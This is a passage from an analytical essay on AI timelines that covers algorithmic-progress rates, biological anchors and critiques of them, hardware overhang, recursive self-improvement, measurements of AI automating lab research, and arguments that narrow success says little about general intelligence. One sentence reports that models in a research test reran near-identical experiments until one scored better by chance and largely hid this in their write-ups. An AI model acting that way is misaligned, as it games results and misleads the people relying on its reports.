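*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates for language models, with halving times of 6 to 8 months, or improvements of about three- to fourfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds a much higher rate, 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. This rate measures the fall in the least computation needed to match an existing capability, and it includes improvements made after the main phase of training. If we combined even the 16-fold figure with 3.6-fold annual growth in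 physical compute, twelve orders of magnitude would take less than seven years. But reproducing a capability with less computation is usually easier than reaching a new one, so this rate probably shouldn't go into a forecast of the first human-level AI.

All these estimates depend on what a gain in efficiency means. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says researchers often define effective compute as training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If an innovation lets a developer reach the same capability with a third of the computation, effective compute triples. This definition is simplest to apply when an innovation saves the same proportion of computation at every scale, but many don't. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* contrasts layer normalization, which speeds up training in both small and large networks, with multi-query attention,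 which saves memory and helps large models much more than small ones. A test on small networks would therefore miss much of the value of multi-query attention. This agrees with Mark Xu's suggestion that newer algorithms are better mainly because they keep improving on large computers. No single yearly rate can therefore describe progress in algorithms at every scale.

The blogger Nostalgebraist had noticed how much the forecast depended on a few inputs. The main complaint was that Cotra's elaborate model amounts to assuming that Moore's law will continue, because if computing gets cheaper for long enough, someone can eventually afford almost any amount of it. Nostalgebraist also mentioned in passing that the forecast for algorithms rested on one paper about image classifiers, which turned out to matter more than the main complaint. Alexander rejects the complaint about Moore's law but agrees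 that a seemingly complicated model could depend on one or two parameters.

Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, identified a related flaw. Cotra gave a wide range for the computation required but used single values for how quickly computation gets cheaper and algorithms improve. This made her results too confident, and she gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely. If she had used ranges for these rates too, a formal analysis might have shown how sensitive the date was to them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recommends that independent researchers test influential models in this way and compare their predictions with what happens. It reports that compute-based models now put AGI in the 2030s.

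A commenter on Cotra's draft defended her framework by comparing it to a climate model. Users can change any input, the commenter argued, so someone who believes that data is the real obstacle can enter a higher requirement. That is a fair defense of the framework as a way to organize a disagreement, but the framework doesn't provide a date until someone chooses the inputs, and most readers remembered the inputs Cotra chose.

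### Can the brain tell us the date?

Yudkowsky thought that better inputs would not fix the method. In a passage of *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* quoted in Alexander's 2022 review, he compares computation with energy. The brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because we know that brains and chips use energy very differently. He argues that they probably use computation very differently too, and that this is less obvious only because we don't know how the brain computes or how the first AGI will. Not knowing how either one computes gives us no basis, in his view, for estimating the computation one needs from the computation the other uses.

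Alexander illustrates the worry with a Victorian scientist who wants to predict spaceflight. The Moon travels through space, so the scientist calculates when ships will be as big as the Moon. Using a doubling time of 18 years and a lunar diameter ten times too small, the scientist arrives at 2052. The scientist measured how fast ships grow quite well, but spaceflight depended on understanding rockets.

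Cotra allowed for new ideas by assuming that better algorithms steadily reduce the computation required. Yudkowsky tested this assumption against the past. If the requirement halves every two to three years, it should have fallen about fiftyfold between 2006 and 2021. Researchers with only the methods of 2006 should then have been able to match any AI system of 2021 by using about fifty times as much computation. He found this unbelievable, because in 2006 researchers were only beginning to learn how to train networks with several layers. His example is persuasive, because a steady rate poorly describes what happens when researchers replace one family of methods with another, even if it may describe improvements within a family.

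Yudkowsky therefore expected that if AGI arrived in 2040, it would come by a route that nobody in 2021 knew how to take. If it came in 2025 by known methods, Cotra's forecast would have been wrong anyway. He also thought her date was more likely to be too late than too early, because many people would be looking for a shortcut. One could reply that the necessary idea might take decades to find, or might need even more computation than current methods. Yudkowsky answered, somewhat reluctantly, with a biological argument of his own. He expected better algorithms to make training less like evolution, which works by blind trial and error, and more like the efficient learning of a child.

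In the discussion of his essay, Vanessa Kosoy suggested that biological anchors could at least provide upper limits. If researchers always find the best algorithm for the computers they have, they should match the brain by the time they have as much computation as biology used, or sooner if biology's algorithm was inefficient. But she pointed out that this reasoning doesn't support the neural network anchors, which get most of the weight in Cotra's forecast. Those anchors are estimates of the compute needed to train a brain-sized network with current methods, and nothing in biology guarantees that such a network would perform like a brain.

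In 2026 Alexander defended Cotra's approach, arguing that it had worked better than Yudkowsky expected. He said that AI had improved largely because developers built huge data centers, that progress had been fairly smooth, and that no new paradigm had replaced deep learning. He added that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, so keeping only the most plausible one, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the date. This shows that the average is not very sensitive to the strangest anchors, but the remaining anchor could still be wrong, since it too assumes that a transformative model needs about as much computation as a brain. Alexander conceded that Yudkowsky was right to expect AGI before 2050.

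One reply to Alexander was that a shift of the kind Yudkowsky described had already happened. Since 2024, developers have trained reasoning models, which work through a problem in a long stretch of text before answering. More computation at that stage improves their answers, so developers can get better results without a much larger training run. According to this reply, GPT-5 probably took less than ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas training compute had grown about a hundredfold between earlier numbered GPT models.

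Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of AI capabilities rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and with more use of reinforcement learning. Alexander acknowledges the acceleration but considers it too small to count as a new paradigm. The acceleration's effect may also be limited, because a model that reasons for long enough costs more than hiring a person.

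Reasoning models are a smaller change than the arrival of deep learning, because they are still large neural networks that developers first train on huge amounts of text. But they are a problem for Cotra's formula, which gives a model a fixed amount of computation per subjective second and measures progress by training compute. A forecaster who had known in 2020 the compute used in every later training run would probably still have failed to predict the acceleration of 2024.

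## Would human-level AI soon be surpassed?

The hardware-parity camp expects AI to surpass human intelligence soon after matching it, because faster chips would speed up the same mind, one AI could take over another's skills, and AIs could help to build better AIs. A few doublings of chip speed, at 18 months each, would produce what Bostrom called "weak superintelligence", a mind with roughly human abilities and much greater speed. Engineers would copy a skill by loading one AI's trained connections into another, which would then need no training of its own.

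Because AI can be copied, a developer with enough computers could also run a great many human-level AIs at once. These mechanisms are largely independent, and some are much better supported than others.

### Speed and copying

At Bostrom's rate of one doubling every 18 months, a mind would become eight times as fast after three doublings, or four and a half years. But if computing gets ten times cheaper only every 10 to 16 years, as AI Impacts found for the years before 2017, each doubling takes three to five years and the same speedup takes 9 to 14 years. Cheaper computing also often means more chips working in parallel, which is more useful for running extra copies of a mind than for speeding up one.

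Making a mind faster doesn't make it wiser. A chess beginner who takes an hour over every move still loses to a master who takes seconds. Speed also doesn't shorten the parts of a project that don't consist of thinking. A year-long research project might involve six months of thought and six months of waiting for experiments. A mind ten times as fast would finish it in 6.6 months, and one a million times as fast would still need six. Speed matters most in fields such as mathematics, where research can proceed without experiments. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, note that AI is now solving extremely complex open problems in mathematics "at a remarkable clip".

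Copying already works as Bostrom described. A developer trains a language model once, and every user then gets the same skills. But copying a model doesn't improve it. An AI that combined the knowledge of a good doctor, a good lawyer and a good physicist would have a wider range than any person, yet it might not outdo the best specialist in any of those fields. Copying alone doesn't produce superintelligence by Bostrom's definition, which requires beating the best minds in practically every field. He was also unsure whether engineers could combine the best parts of several AIs, since that depends on how far the AIs consist of standard modules. Separately trained neural networks mostly lack such modules, because each stores the same skill in different parameters.

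### Hardware overhang

A hardware overhang is a stock of computing power larger than human-level software would need on the day someone creates it. As an illustration, suppose that one human-level mind needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Carlsmith's main estimate for the brain, and that its developer owns a data center with 10²¹ usable FLOP/s:

10²¹ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 10⁶ minds

The developer could run a million human-level AIs on the first day. Since each could work 168 hours a week, they would put in as many hours as 4.2 million people working 40-hour weeks.

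The result depends on how efficient the first human-level software is. The same data center could run 10,000 minds that each need 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, but only one that needs 10²¹. The first human-level AI might well be inefficient, because developers can already get better answers from a model by letting it reason for longer, at greater cost. In that case, there would be no overhang at first. Few could afford human-level AI, and the number of copies would grow only as the price fell.

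However, the computing power needed for training is a reason to expect an overhang. To train GPT-3 in a month, a developer would need roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which is enough to run nearly 30,000 copies of it at ten words a second. In general, anyone who has just trained a large model has a computer that can run thousands of copies of it.

The overhang also grows the longer the software lags behind the hardware. If computing power doubles every 18 months, a delay of 20 years after hardware parity multiplies the number of minds a developer can run by about 10,000. So if the narrow-task skeptics are right that missing ideas are holding AI back, they have some reason to expect a more abrupt change once someone finds those ideas. Forecasters who think the software will follow the hardware immediately should expect a smaller overhang.

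A million copies of one AI would be less useful than a million different researchers, because the copies have the same training and would tend to make the same mistakes. Some work also has to happen in sequence, since researchers can't plan the second experiment until they know the result of the first. An Epoch AI report of July 2026, which *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites, argues that such limits could delay a runaway rise in machine intelligence even after AI does all the research. Running the copies would also take up chips needed for their experiments.

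### Can AI research sustain its own acceleration?

AI improving AI is the mechanism that could have the largest effect. The statistician I. J. Good was certain in 1965 that a machine much smarter than people would set off an "intelligence explosion", because it could build machines smarter than itself.

Tom Davidson built this feedback into a forecast in 2023. His model extends the Biological Anchors forecast by letting AI do some cognitive tasks before it can do all of them, including part of the research on chips and algorithms. That research then speeds up, effective compute grows faster, and the next AI can do a larger share of the tasks. Davidson's median estimate was that it would take about three years to go from AI that could do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could do all of them.

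A simplified calculation shows why most of the acceleration comes late. If AI instantly does a share f of the tasks, and people put all their hours into the rest, the work goes 1/(1 − f) times as fast. The work is 1.25 times as fast when AI does 20 percent of the tasks, twice as fast at 50 percent, ten times at 90 percent and a hundred times at 99 percent. Davidson's equations are more elaborate and allow for shortages of computing power. In his model, AI research is already going much faster by the time AI can do everything people can, so there is no obvious reason for progress to pause there. The weak point is his estimate that going from 1 percent to 100 percent automation takes six orders of magnitude more training compute. Nobody has measured this gap, and a larger one would mean a slower transition.

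Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when the feedback would be strong enough to keep accelerating without extra people or chips. They argue that Good's explosion doesn't follow automatically, because good ideas may get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. Let A be the efficiency of AI algorithms, and let E be the percentage by which the pace of improvement rises when A rises by 1 percent. E combines two effects. Past progress makes further progress easier or harder, and better algorithms make AI a more capable researcher. If the number of people and chips stays fixed,

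growth rate of A ∝ A^(E − 1)

so progress speeds up only if E is greater than 1. As an illustration, suppose the first doubling of A takes 12 months. With E at 1.2, the next two take 10.4 and 9.1 months, and if E never changed, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than eight years. With E at 0.8, the next two take 13.8 and 15.8 months, and progress gradually slows. In industries from farming to semiconductors, past progress has made further progress so much harder that E is well below 1. AI's contribution to research would have to make up the difference.

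Cunningham and colleagues estimate how large that contribution must be, using Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities. Each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Based on reports from AI engineers, they estimate that the actual gain has been about 9 percent per point since the launch of coding agents, programs that write and run code by themselves. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025, and Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report 166 for Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. Over those 12 points, 15 percent compounds to more than fivefold and 9 percent to less than threefold. Cunningham and colleagues call their estimate rough and think the figure has been rising, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

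Progress can still be fast below this threshold, since AI companies keep adding people and chips, and it can stall above it. One reason is that experiments need computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10 percent of its research compute in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. AI may also improve some parts of the process and not others. If two steps each take half the computation and AI eliminates the computation for one of them, total efficiency only doubles. Some improvements also have a limit, since code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most become twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore consider growth spurts likely, in which AI progress speeds up for a while and is then held back by the parts AI cannot yet improve.

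### Is there a single moment of human level?

Bostrom wrote of AI "reaching" human level, as if it would happen on a particular date. Cunningham and colleagues instead distinguish the narrow capabilities that help to improve algorithms from the broad capabilities that matter to the rest of the economy. Narrow capabilities could accelerate without broad ones, especially if progress is fastest in work that is easy to check. An AI company might then have AI that is superhuman at optimizing code while most jobs still need people.

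AI abilities are uneven even within research. Hall and Myers tested models on political science against the published work of a leading scholar. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. Judgment about what to study is also hard to test, because experts disagree about it. Researchers at Anthropic asked experienced AI safety researchers which proposal they preferred in each of 92 pairs of research proposals, and estimated that other researchers would agree with the answers only about 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

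How soon human-level AI would be surpassed depends on what counts as human level. If an AI has to match people at everything, it won't reach human level until its weakest ability does. By then it will probably be far ahead at most other things, so superintelligence could follow soon after. If matching people at most tasks is enough, AI will reach human level earlier, but superintelligence could take much longer to follow, depending on how hard the remaining weaknesses are to fix.

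### How long did AI take to cross the human range?

The gap between a beginner and a champion looks enormous to people, but it may be small compared with the range of possible ability. If so, AI should cross it quickly. On particular tasks, we can check the dates:

| Task | Level of a weak or less practiced person | Level of the best people | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1967 | 1997 | 30 years |
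| Go | 1968 | 2016 | 48 years |
| Recognizing objects in photographs | 2013 | 2015 | 2 years |

Chess programs took thirty years to progress from Mac Hack's win against an amateur in a 1967 tournament to Deep Blue's defeat of Kasparov. Go programs took 48 years to make similar progress. The first, written by Albert Zobrist in 1968, could beat only complete beginners, and AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of his generation, in 2016. For object recognition, the organizers of the leading contest tested two people, who made errors on about 12 percent and 5 percent of the pictures. The winning program of 2013 did slightly better than the first person, and a program from early 2015 did slightly better than the second. Two people are a poor sample of humanity, so the range of human ability is probably wider than these scores suggest, and programs probably took longer to cross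 it.

Machines sometimes crossed the upper part of the range of human ability much faster. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion but a modest professional by world standards, in October 2015, and Lee only five months later. In chess, Deep Thought, the forerunner of Deep Blue, beat a grandmaster in 1988, nine years before a machine beat the world champion. Programs in both games kept improving and are now far stronger than any person, so nothing about human ability seems to act as a barrier.

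But games are unusually favorable to machines, since a program can practice quickly against itself. In 2017 a successor to AlphaGo played 4.9 million games in three days. A researcher who needs a month of computing to test an idea can't learn nearly that fast. Mantell and Stewart report that the best models recently went from struggling at the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90 percent of runs at its basic difficulty within six months. The crossing times support the claim that AI won't stop at human level on a task, but they range from two years to 48, so they don't show how long a general system would take.

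### How much AI research does AI do now?

AI companies have begun using AI in their own research, so outsiders can partly measure the feedback that Bostrom predicted. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese news site IT之家, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into 542 categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation on a six-level scale. "Leads" is the second-highest level, at which the AI does most of a task from a general instruction and people only supervise. No kind of work reached the top level,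 full autonomy.

The rise within six months is striking even if the ratings, which came from Anthropic's own model, are somewhat generous. But the figure is a share of tasks, and it doesn't measure how much faster research is going or how important the tasks are. If those tasks had taken up 26 percent of people's hours and now took none, people would get through the rest only 1.35 times as fast by the simple formula above, apart from any help AI gave them elsewhere. Sarma and colleagues suggest that forecasters who expect AGI late should revise their assumptions if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. Anthropic's figure is about half that threshold, though the two definitions may differ.

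*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether AI models make good research decisions, using eight problems such as choosing the best training text for a small language model. The tested model only designed experiments and interpreted the results, while another AI, the same in every run, wrote the code. Each attempt could use one graphics chip for 40 hours. The study also recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and compared the models with the best human attempt on each. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed roughly 17 hours to get as far as the best expert did in 40. GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 0.03 on the same measure.

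The best expert on each problem was the best of about three people, so this comparison is with good researchers, not the world's best. TasteVal also does not measure skill at choosing problems. Its problems came with a clear score and fitted on a single chip, whereas AI companies run many large experiments at once and often have to invent their own measures of success. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four problems, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half, although with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. The models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. None of the models' 540 submissions included a component that was new to the literature, but none of the experts' submissions did either, which weakens this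 as evidence against AI.

AI has done worse on tests that do call for invention. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked two models to devise a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved at most 15 percent of the human method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, and Claude Fable 5 achieved nothing. Both reran nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance, and their write-ups largely hid this. Newer models that had probably seen the published method in training still fell short of it. At Princeton, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues gave a system based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished conference papers, then had the papers' authors grade its work. According to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), the system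 did the engineering well and ran hundreds of experiments in a few days, but it settled on hypotheses too early and scored 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6. Stronger models have come out since, so these results may already understate what AI can do.

None of these tests shows whether AI progress as a whole has sped up. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* makes this point about public benchmarks and argues that only evidence from inside AI companies can answer the question. METR gathered some of that evidence in the autumn of 2026, when its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its rate from March 2024 to October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times. It guesses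 that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. When models from all developers are included, the acceleration is only 1.4-fold.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The guess of 80 percent deserves particular caution because capabilities also accelerated in 2024, and Epoch AI found that the timing of that acceleration matched the arrival of reasoning models. But the estimate of a speedup comes from outsiders with unusual access. They also judged, in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the company's July models had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research.

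Researchers can work much faster without progress speeding up as much. In a pilot study, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a training program run faster. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with the older Opus 4.6, a 1.8-fold speedup on one task. How this would affect overall progress is guesswork. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guesses that progress doubles when researchers work about five times as fast, while an estimate by Anthropic implies about 40 times. The more experiments and computing power limit research, the closer the true figure is to 40.

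Jaffe and Sherburn put their results into two models of future progress, in what they call naive extrapolations. In the AI Futures Project's model, the median date for superintelligence moves from mid-2030 to late 2028. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, better choice of experiments adds a source of feedback that the original estimate of 9 percent left out. This makes the acceleration self-sustaining over most of the plausible range, provided that AI directs every experiment and companies spend no research money on people. If a third of the money still goes to human researchers, the acceleration sustains itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30 percent of spending. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, salaries have made up around a third of the cost of training models. Experiments take most of the research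 compute. On these figures, the acceleration would probably not sustain itself until AI had taken over much of the work that researchers still do.

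## Why might success on narrow tasks say little about general intelligence?

The narrow-task skeptics think that a program's success at one task often doesn't show that general intelligence is near, because the program can succeed with a method that is useless for most other tasks. People usually judge how close AI is to human level by what it can already do, and when a program beats a chess champion or wins a quiz show, many conclude that general intelligence is nearer than they thought.

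### The first-step fallacy

In the 1950s, machine translation engineers made quick progress with mechanical dictionaries, which replaced each word or phrase with its counterpart in another language. The output was poor, but many researchers expected a working system soon. Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, quotes the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel on why they were wrong. They had solved many problems, but only the simplest ones, and the "few" that remained were very hard. One of Bar-Hillel's examples was the sentence "The box was in the pen." A reader who knows how big boxes are realizes that the pen must be a playpen, but a mechanical dictionary contains no such knowledge.

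Bar-Hillel coined the term "first-step fallacy" for this mistake, and Dreyfus applied it to AI in general. Daniel Bobrow's 1960s program STUDENT is an example. It solved algebra problems written in simple English, and Bobrow described it as a first step toward communicating with computers in ordinary language. But the program always took "times" to mean multiplication, so it read "the number of times I went to the movies" as "the number of" multiplied by "I went to the movies."

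Dreyfus found the same pattern of early success and later disappointment in chess. In 1956 a program at Los Alamos beat a beginner on a reduced board, but nine years later chess programs still played badly, and a ten-year-old novice had beaten one of the best known. Dreyfus explained this by dividing chess thinking into "counting out", or working through possible moves one by one, and "zeroing in", or noticing which part of the board deserves attention. Computers could count out, but the number of possibilities grows exponentially with the number of moves considered. If each side has about 30 legal moves, there are 30⁴, or 810,000, ways to play the next four moves and about 660 billion ways to play the next eight. Searching four moves ahead is therefore only a tiny fraction of the work of searching eight.

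The AI researchers Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal." Dreyfus answered that the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward flight to the moon by this definition. The better-known version, which Mitchell quotes, comes from Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, and has a monkey instead of a man. Climbing a 30-meter tree brings the monkey closer to the moon by less than a ten-millionth of the distance. The bigger problem is that the monkey can't climb past the top of the tree.

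The analogy describes a mistake people could be making about AI, but it doesn't show that they are making it. We know how tall trees are and how far away the moon is, but nobody knows how far current AI methods can go or how much general intelligence requires. In 1965, Dreyfus asked whether AI was on a continuum, like a vehicle that gets harder and harder to accelerate as it approaches the speed of light, or faced a gap that its methods could never cross. He thought the gap was more likely.

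Hubert Dreyfus turned out to be wrong about chess. Deep Blue beat Kasparov mainly by searching through possible moves, with chips fast enough to make up for its inability to focus on the promising ones as a human player does. Yet the first-step fallacy is the mistake of assuming that success on a narrow task is a step toward general intelligence, and Deep Blue's victory illustrates it better than the weak programs of 1965 did, because Deep Blue had reached the top of the game and still could do almost nothing else.

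In 2021, Mitchell listed translating between hundreds of languages among the things that had proved relatively easy for machines. The successful systems learned from enormous collections of text rather than building on the mechanical dictionary. Bar-Hillel was probably right that the dictionary was a poor first step, but its failure was weak evidence about whether computers would ever translate well.

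### Mitchell's four fallacies

Mitchell thinks predictions about AI are often too confident because people make one or more of these assumptions:

1. Narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence.
2. What is easy for people is easy for machines, and what is hard for people is hard for machines.
3. Words like "read," "learn" and "understand" mean much the same for a program as for a person.
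4. Intelligence is all in the brain.

The first assumption is the first-step fallacy. It affects timelines directly because a forecaster who makes it counts every success as progress toward general intelligence. The second assumption, the subject of Moravec's paradox, leads forecasters to misjudge how hard the remaining tasks are.

The third mainly leads people to exaggerate what AI can already do. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about "wishful mnemonics," labels that describe what programmers hope a program does. A researcher who calls the main part of a program UNDERSTAND may come to believe that it understands. McDermott's advice was to call it G0034 and see whether anyone was still convinced. Mitchell finds the same problem in the names of tests. When programs outscored people on tests of "reading comprehension," headlines said computers were getting better than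 humans at reading, although the tests covered only a limited version of that ability. A forecaster can avoid this mistake by describing exactly what a program did, but can't use that description to date the arrival of AGI.

Mitchell's fourth fallacy, that intelligence is all in the brain, is aimed at forecasts based on the brain's computing power. She quotes Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and objects that it leaves out the body. Research on embodied cognition suggests that thinking depends heavily on the systems we use to sense and move, and that even abstract concepts grow out of physical experience. If so, a computer with a brain's processing power might still lack something it needs, and reaching that power would be a less useful milestone.

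It is hard to say how much this would delay human-level AI. One commenter on Mitchell's paper found "embodied cognition" a slippery idea, because some neural networks already combined images with language and others learned by acting in simulated environments. Mitchell's position seems fairly moderate. She argued that intelligence is difficult to understand without considering the body and its surroundings, and that machines are unlikely to get common sense from data alone. But according to *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems*, a workshop report (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021), she didn't claim that anything in addition to the brain produces intelligence. Language models have since picked up much everyday knowledge from text, which counts against the strongest version of her claim about common sense.

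At the workshop, she added a fifth fallacy, the idea that intelligence can exist in a pure form, separate from an agent's goals, biases and limitations. This fallacy is more about what a superintelligence might be like than when one might arrive.

### Moravec's paradox

In a 1988 passage that Mitchell quotes, Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but that giving them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old was difficult or impossible. He argued that natural selection had hundreds of millions of years to improve our ancestors' sensing and movement, but has hardly begun to work on abstract reasoning, which is very recent. He concluded that reasoning isn't inherently very difficult and only seems so because we are bad at it.

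Walking across a room feels effortless because the brain does the work unconsciously. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that "we're least aware of what our minds do best." We therefore tend to overlook the difficulty of the skills that took evolution longest to develop. Mitchell argues that the AI researcher Andrew Ng made this mistake in 2016, when he suggested that AI could probably automate, then or soon afterward, any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second.

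The observation skeptics cite most often thus comes from a founder of the hardware-parity camp. Moravec didn't think it was a problem for his forecasts, because he explained it by how much computation each ability needs. By his estimates, a 1-MIPS computer could be a million times better than a person at arithmetic and still have far too little power to see as a person does. He expected machines to match our older abilities once they had enough computing power. The skeptics need only his claim, which both camps accept, that a task's difficulty for people is a bad guide to its difficulty for machines.

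This also means that some impressive human abilities could be easier to automate than they look. The commenter on Mitchell's paper argued that if chess and Go were easy, mathematics and physics might be too. Another reader objected that mathematics is open-ended, unlike chess and Go, which are finite games. The first commenter now looks right about mathematics, since AI is solving extremely hard open problems. Given the paradox, though, success in mathematics may be weak evidence about abilities that people find easy.

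The paradox may partly reflect which tasks attract attention. Nobody is surprised when a task is easy for both people and machines, or hard for both, so people mostly discuss the tasks on which the two differ. Looking only at those tasks would make the paradox seem like a general rule even if how hard a task is for people were unrelated to how hard it is for machines. One exception to the paradox is recognizing objects in photographs, which is effortless for people. Programs went from roughly the level of a weaker human to that of a stronger one in about two years. The asymmetry still persisted in 2021, when Millhouse and colleagues called it "surprisingly resilient."

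### Does narrow success show how far AI has come?

Moravec compared computer performance to water slowly flooding a landscape of human abilities, and this picture offers a reply to the first-step fallacy. If the water rises across the whole landscape together, success on one task shows how high it has risen for every other task. Moravec based this on the fact that computers are universal machines, which can run a program for any task that anyone knows how to describe as a computation. In 1998 he expected the water to cover even the highest peaks within half a century.

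Deep Blue was a poor measure of computers' general ability because its special chips gave it about 3,000 times as much processing power for chess as for anything else. Moravec therefore predicted that machines would begin to match people at more common skills once general-purpose computers became faster than Deep Blue was at chess. General-purpose computers passed that speed long ago, and computers have become good at recognizing speech and images, though new methods and more data also contributed.

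Moravec's picture is also testable only if we can estimate the height of each ability before a machine reaches it. Otherwise, we can call whatever machines have mastered low ground and everything else high ground, and the picture will fit any outcome. Moravec gave rough computing requirements for robot vision in advance, but for social interaction he could estimate only what the whole brain might need. Better algorithms can also lower the heights, as later chess programs played better than Deep Blue with less computation.

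### Skill and the ability to acquire it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, proposes judging a machine's intelligence by how efficiently it acquires new skills rather than by the skills it already has. He begins by explaining why chess misled people. Nobody is born knowing how to play, so anyone who plays well must have used a general ability to learn, and it is reasonable to infer that a strong player is intelligent. The same inference doesn't work for a machine that became good at chess some other way. In the 1970s many researchers thought that a champion program would have to plan, remember and learn as people do, but chess turned out to require none of this.

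Chollet describes two ways developers can give a program skill without making it more intelligent. The first is to build in knowledge of the task, as Deep Blue's programmers did. In that case the intelligence belongs to the programmers, not the program.

The second is to provide a huge amount of practice. A program could store millions of situations from a video game, each with a good response. In a new situation, it would look up the most similar stored one and copy the response. With enough stored situations, such a program could play almost any video game well. Storing more would make it better at the game, but no better at handling anything that differs from what it has stored.

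Chollet defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. A system is more intelligent if it needs less built-in knowledge and less experience to become good at a wide range of tasks, and it gets more credit for tasks that differ more from those it has met. He also asks whether the developers could have prepared the system for the task, since a program may never have seen a situation that its programmer anticipated. In 2019 he distinguished four degrees of generalization:

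| Degree | What the system can handle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only cases that its rules fully cover | A tic-tac-toe program that checks every position |
| Local | New cases of a familiar kind | A program that tells cats from dogs in new photographs |
| Broad | Unforeseen situations in one area of activity | A robot that can make coffee in a stranger's kitchen |
| Extreme | Entirely new tasks in many areas | Human beings |

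OpenAI Five, a program that played the team video game Dota 2, is Chollet's best example of skill that comes from extensive training rather than general intelligence. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. But when OpenAI let the public play against it, players who weren't champions found strategies within days that beat it reliably. It could also play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

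A person who had practiced for 10,000 hours would have about 1/39,000 as much experience as OpenAI Five. That comparison is a little unfair, because a person comes to the game already knowing how to see, talk and guess what opponents will do. Under Chollet's definition, these abilities would count as prior knowledge, and accounting for them reduces the difference in efficiency by an amount that is hard to measure.

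Not everyone defines intelligence this way. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's definition, one speaker agrees that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all we intuitively mean by the word. At the 2021 workshop, David Krakauer, the president of the Santa Fe Institute, was more willing than other speakers to call a system intelligent if it was competent in a narrow domain.

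Forecasts may depend less on what we call intelligence than on what AI can do. An employer doesn't care whether an AI needed a thousand times more practice than a person if it does the job and someone has already paid for the training. Chollet accepts that skill is the right measure when the task itself is the goal. He objects to using that measure for work that keeps presenting situations nobody prepared for. For example, he cites research in which 30 million training situations were not enough for a neural network to learn to drive by imitating examples. So a forecaster needs to know how much human work AI can do with skills developed in advance, and how much requires learning on the spot.

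### Shortcut learning

A program can also do well on a test without having the skill that the test is supposed to measure. In shortcut learning, a neural network finds a pattern in its training data that usually leads to the right answer for the wrong reason. Mitchell cites a 2019 experiment in which Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen trained several networks, including Google's language model BERT, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. BERT did well on the standard test, but the researchers suspected that it was mostly checking whether the two sentences used the same words. They wrote pairs for which this method gives the wrong answer, such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor." BERT mostly judged that the second sentence in such pairs followed from the first.

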